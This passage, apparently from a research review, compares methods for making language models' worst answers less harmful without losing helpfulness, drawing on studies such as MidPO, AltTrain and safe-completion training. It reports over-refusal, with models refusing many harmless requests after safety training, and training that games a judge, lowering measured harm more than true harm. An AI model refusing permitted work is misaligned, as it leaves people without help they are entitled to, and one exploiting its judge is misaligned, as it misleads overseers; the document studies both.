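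Training a model against a judge changes the judge's error rates. Suppose 1% of responses are severe and the judge catches 90% of them. Training removes 95% of the severe responses that the judge can detect and none of the others. The measured rate falls 20-fold, from 0.9% to 0.045%, but the true rate falls only sevenfold, to 0.145%. The judge now misses 69% of severe responses instead of 10%. The true rate would be higher if training also taught the model to write more of the harmful responses that the judge misses, an effect analogous to reward over-optimization. The developer should therefore use a judge that played no part in training and measure its sensitivity on harmful responses from the final checkpoint.

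### How failed training shows up in the results

The table lists four ways in which training can seem to succeed.

| Failure | What improves | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal | Mean cost and CVaR | Over-refusal rises, mean reward falls, and the best of N answers is hardly better than the average one |
| Lower mean cost with an unchanged tail | Mean cost | CVaR stays about the same, because the drop comes from responses that were already safe |
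| Higher reward without better human ratings | Mean and best-of-N reward | People prefer the new answers only about half the time, even when the reward model strongly favors them |
| Tail gains confined to the training prompts | CVaR on training prompts | CVaR hardly changes on new prompts or on rewordings of the old ones |

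## What experiments show about separating the two tails

Training separates the two tails if it makes a model's worst responses less harmful without making the model less helpful. Its best-of-N answers to harmless requests must not get worse, and it must not refuse more of those requests. In the terms Chen and colleagues use for RACO, the new model then dominates the old one, meaning it is no worse on any goal and better on at least one.

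To show that something got no worse, the developer should decide how large a loss would matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

None of the studies in the table ran all three tests on one model. Three of the studies appear here for the first time. In *MidPO*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) combined a safety specialist and a helpfulness specialist in one model. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces AltTrain, which teaches a model to judge a request before answering it. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with several safety rewards at once.

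| Study | Worst harms | Best of several answers | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | No, only averages | No | No |
| Chaudhary and colleagues (RA-RLHF) | Average over the hardest prompts | No | No |
| *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* | Average of the worst 20% and larger shares | No | No |
| Chittepu and colleagues (RAD) | CVaR and similar measures | No | No |
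| Balashankar and colleagues (InfAlign) | Win rate of the worst of N | Win rate of the best of N, in a different model | No |
| Yuan and colleagues (safe-completions) | Severity of unsafe answers | No | Average helpfulness |
| Qi and colleagues (MidPO) | No, only averages | No | No |
| *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (AltTrain) | No, only shares of harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved in three attempts | Refusal rate |
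| Sun and colleagues (SAVeR²) | A score over repeated samples, for one model | No | Refusal rate |

Most of these studies report average helpfulness and the share of safe answers, which are only indirect evidence about the tails. Even if 97% of answers are safe, the worst 1% can all be severe failures. Average helpfulness can also rise while the best answers get worse, as happened with Bagirov and colleagues' programming model.

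### Training on outputs instead of refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion training comes closest to meeting the harm condition without a loss on harmless requests. Yuan and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to react to how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks when the wording was neutral, but refused when a more suspicious wording asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the wording was neutral, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

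A controlled experiment compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained with refusals and one with safe-completions. A grading model scored four sampled answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones.

Among safe answers, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. An answer that only refuses scores 1 and one that offers a useful alternative scores 3, so the gain on malicious requests mostly reflects better refusals.

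In the human ratings, the tail improved while the average hardly moved. The lowest safety ratings became a third less common, but the average rose only from 2.51 to 2.57 on a scale from 0 to 3. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's content policy, so the improvement does not depend on the company's definition of harm.

The one setback was on malicious requests involving illicit behavior, where the safe-completion version gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

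This is good evidence that training can make failures milder without making average answers to harmless requests worse. It leaves the upper tail of helpfulness untested. The researchers had four graded answers per prompt and could have compared the best of each four, but they report averages.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on making safe responses more useful. Its method keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the refusal toward explanations and constructive alternatives. This can improve refusals of dangerous requests, but when the model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the user still gets no direct answer.

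### Separate experts for safety and helpfulness

MidPO gives each goal its own weights. Qi and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and used a variant of direct preference optimization to train two small add-ons, a safety expert and a helpfulness expert. Each is a low-rank update to one weight matrix in every layer. A router then decides how strongly to apply each expert to each token:

$$\text{output} = W h + a\,B_s A_s h + b\,B_h A_h h$$

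Here $W$ is the original matrix, $h$ is its input, and $B_s A_s$ and $B_h A_h$ are the safety and helpfulness experts. The router sets $a$ and $b$ to values between 0 and 1.

The router learns from pairs of responses. It should favor the more helpful response if that response is safe, and the other response otherwise. An extra loss term pushes $a$ toward 0 and $b$ toward 1 to limit use of the safety expert to cases where it is needed.

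The table shows how often each model beat Alpaca-7B on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 risky questions, according to a cost model and a reward model.

| Model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety expert alone | 85.1% | 34.9% |
| Helpfulness expert alone | 63.1% | 76.0% |
| Both experts at half strength | 69.5% | 56.7% |
| Both experts with the router (MidPO) | 88.7% | 70.3% |
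| One ordinary model trained on the router's data | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 85.0% | 52.7% |

The router clearly matters, since applying both experts at half strength did much worse. The separate experts matter less, because one ordinary model trained on the same pairs as the router came within about 4 points of MidPO on safety and 3 on helpfulness. That model roughly matched Safe RLHF on safety and beat it by almost 15 points on helpfulness. Most of MidPO's lead in helpfulness over Safe RLHF therefore seems to come from the choice of training pairs, which a developer can copy without splitting the model.

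These scores come from cost and reward models that were also used in training, so they may overstate MidPO's performance. When GPT-4o was the judge, MidPO had a smaller lead over Safe RLHF, scoring 77.8% against 76.0% for safety and 59.6% against 51.6% for helpfulness. Across three datasets and both kinds of judge, MidPO averaged 86.2% for safety and 63.1% for helpfulness, compared with 79.2% and 51.3% for Safe RLHF.

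These are still win rates on mostly risky prompts. They don't measure how harmful the worst answers were, or how good the best of several answers to an ordinary question would be. MidPO also takes three training runs, one for each expert and one for the router.

### Filters and the rates of deployed models

A developer can also train the model mainly for helpfulness and use a separate classifier to block harmful requests and answers. The model keeps its best answers, apart from those the classifier blocks by mistake. But this moves part of the task out of the fine-tuning run, so the model itself still writes harmful answers as often as before, and anyone who runs its weights without the classifier will get them.

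The product's error rates combine those of the model and the classifier. Claude Opus 4.5's rates were 0.22% for harmful responses and 0.23% for over-refusal. If the developer added a classifier that caught 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocked 0.5% of the harmless ones, the harm rate would fall to about 0.01%, but over-refusal would rise to 0.73%, most of it from the classifier. Anthropic made the same trade-off when it gave Claude Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards a wider margin.

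The rates for Opus 4.5 show that one product can score well on both averages, but they don't measure severity, the best of several answers or the effect of repeated attempts.

Sun and colleagues give some idea of how much failure rates rise when a model answers more than once. On Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark of risky requests, Claude 4 Sonnet failed 1.0% of the time when it gave one answer and 3.3% of the time on Safe@k, a stricter score that appears to require every one of several answers to be safe. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 4.6% to 9.3%. Both models date from 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

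### What safety training costs reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers often test them on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and a loss of ability is easy to see. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions, using two kinds of answer. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains longer reasoning. Accuracy in the table is the average score on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

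| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut accuracy in half. The model became less accurate than it had been before any reasoning training, when it scored 40.8%. This was a crude form of safety training, though, because the dataset contained no ordinary questions and taught the model to stop thinking almost immediately.

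How training changes the weights also matters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained models on the DirectRefusal data with LoRA, which restricts weight updates to a low rank. Ordinary fine-tuning changed most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model in many directions, with an effective rank of about 40 to 100. LoRA with a rank of 1 made three models about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning did, and they kept most of their accuracy.

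The proposed explanation is that safety training needs only a few directions, while reasoning depends on many. In a simplified mathematical model, an update does more damage to an existing ability when it includes more unnecessary directions, and less when the ability depends on more directions. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA will be less useful for protecting simpler abilities. The experiments matched this prediction, since LoRA no longer helped when the ability to protect was ordinary instruction-following. A developer of a chat assistant therefore can't rely on LoRA to preserve instruction-following during safety training.

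Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight answers to each reasoning question to estimate average accuracy, not the chance that at least one was right. They also left out adversarial attacks, which they say usually require defenses beyond fine-tuning, such as external classifiers.

Other remedies change the safety data or the training algorithm. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes examples of both, including a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples resembling a model's own writing do less damage to reasoning. The SafeChain data came from a DeepSeek model, and training another DeepSeek model on it lowered that model's GPQA score by only 1 point. But the training reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

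*ThinkSafe* has the model write its own safety examples and reports a favorable balance between safety and reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before reasoning about it. The trained model's accuracy on single answers stayed close to the original model's, while a competing method, R2D, lowered one model's accuracy on every test.

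A model can keep its accuracy and still refuse far more requests. Sun and colleagues protected reasoning by applying gradient surgery to the safety gradient. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% accuracy, compared with 65.5% before training. The next table shows its behavior on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look alarming.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
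|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 96.1% | 22.3% |

Adding harmless examples halved the refusals and lowered the safety score by 3 points, but the model still refused almost five times as often as before training. The safety scores published alongside the 64.8% accuracy match those of the model trained without harmless examples, so the good accuracy and the lower refusal rate seem to come from different models.

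The method also worked on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Failures on Safe@k fell from 11.2% to 4.0%, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This comes closer to a worst-of-N result than most studies do, but Safe@k counts failures without measuring their severity.

### The closest test of both tails

AltTrain provides the most direct evidence about several attempts. Its training set has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. In each example, the model restates the problem, writes one sentence on whether the request is harmful, and then stops if it is or solves the problem if it isn't. The table compares four DeepSeek models before and after training. The harm rates are averages over six sets of harmful requests, some of them disguised, and the refusal rates are for the harmless prompts in XSTest.

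| Parameters | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Mathematics problems solved in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 82.2% → 14.3% | 0% → 31.6% | 78.4% → 78.3% |
| 8 billion | 83.5% → 4.8% | 0.4% → 14.0% | 69.9% → 73.1% |
| 14 billion | 78.8% → 6.4% | 0.8% → 20.8% | 82.0% → 85.2% |
| 32 billion | 82.5% → 3.7% | 0% → 11.2% | 86.2% → 84.1% |

Harmful answers became much rarer, and the models solved about as many problems in three attempts as before, with an average gain of about 1 point. The mathematics tests had only 230 problems, so a rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5. This interval rules out a large drop like the one after DirectRefusal, but not a modest loss.

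The models failed the third condition, however, because all of them refused more harmless requests. After training on a larger set of 3,000 examples, the two models tested each refused only six of the 250 harmless prompts (2.4%). Their harm rates stayed low, at 10.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and average accuracy on single attempts barely changed. But the results for three attempts come from the models trained on the smaller set.

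AltTrain also helped against an attacker that could adapt its requests over as many as eight turns. Across ten tasks and four models, successful attacks fell from 21 out of 40 to six. A single harmful response counted as a success, so the test resembles worst-of-N, but it treats every success as equally harmful.

An unchanged success rate over several attempts doesn't show that the model's answers stayed equally varied. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares two training methods that moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions. On the mathematics tests, any differences in success rates within 8 to 32 attempts were no larger than noise. Lost variety may not matter for a problem with one correct answer, but it could matter a lot to someone choosing the best of 16 essays.

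### Crude training or a real conflict

Much of the trade-off seems to come from crude training data. In AltTrain's experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, changing the mix of examples simply traded one problem for the other:

| Training examples | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, none harmless | 2.3% | 84.4% |
| 1,000, of which 100 harmless | 14.3% | 31.6% |
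| 1,000, of which 500 harmless | 73.4% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 10.4% | 2.4% |

With 3,000 examples, the model refused almost as few harmless requests as in the third row and gave a seventh as many harmful answers, so safety and helpfulness are not as incompatible as the first three rows alone might suggest. MidPO's comparison also suggests this, since better training pairs brought most of the gain in helpfulness without separate experts.

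Models also give harmful answers because they fail to recognize harmful requests, and training can reduce this problem. When the researchers removed the sentence in which AltTrain's models judge the request, harmful answers rose from 14.3% to 31.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.8% to 15.6% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The judgment is still unreliable. The smaller model refused to explain how to kill a Python process but accepted a request, framed as educational, about producing a toxic gas.

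Better recognition can't remove the conflict when the same information is both useful and dangerous, which Yuan and colleagues say is true of most high-risk biology questions. On their 620 prompts about biological risk, the safe-completion version was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful on the four-point scale, so plain refusals had been less helpful than they safely could be. But a researcher who needs the withheld details still doesn't get them, and the helpfulness scores, which cover only safe answers, don't measure that loss.

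If no permitted answer to a dual-use question deserves more than a 3, sampling 1,000 answers instead of 16 won't raise the best score above 3. This loss is easy to overlook in an average over all prompts. If 1% of prompts lose a full point, average best-of-N helpfulness falls by only 0.01. Developers should therefore report best-of-N helpfulness on dual-use questions separately.

The size of this loss depends partly on the developer's policy. OpenAI's earlier policy was to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. Its newer policy restricts answers that would make harmful action materially easier, so it permits general information that the earlier one excluded. Training can help a model follow the policy closely, but people have to decide how much useful detail to give up for safety.
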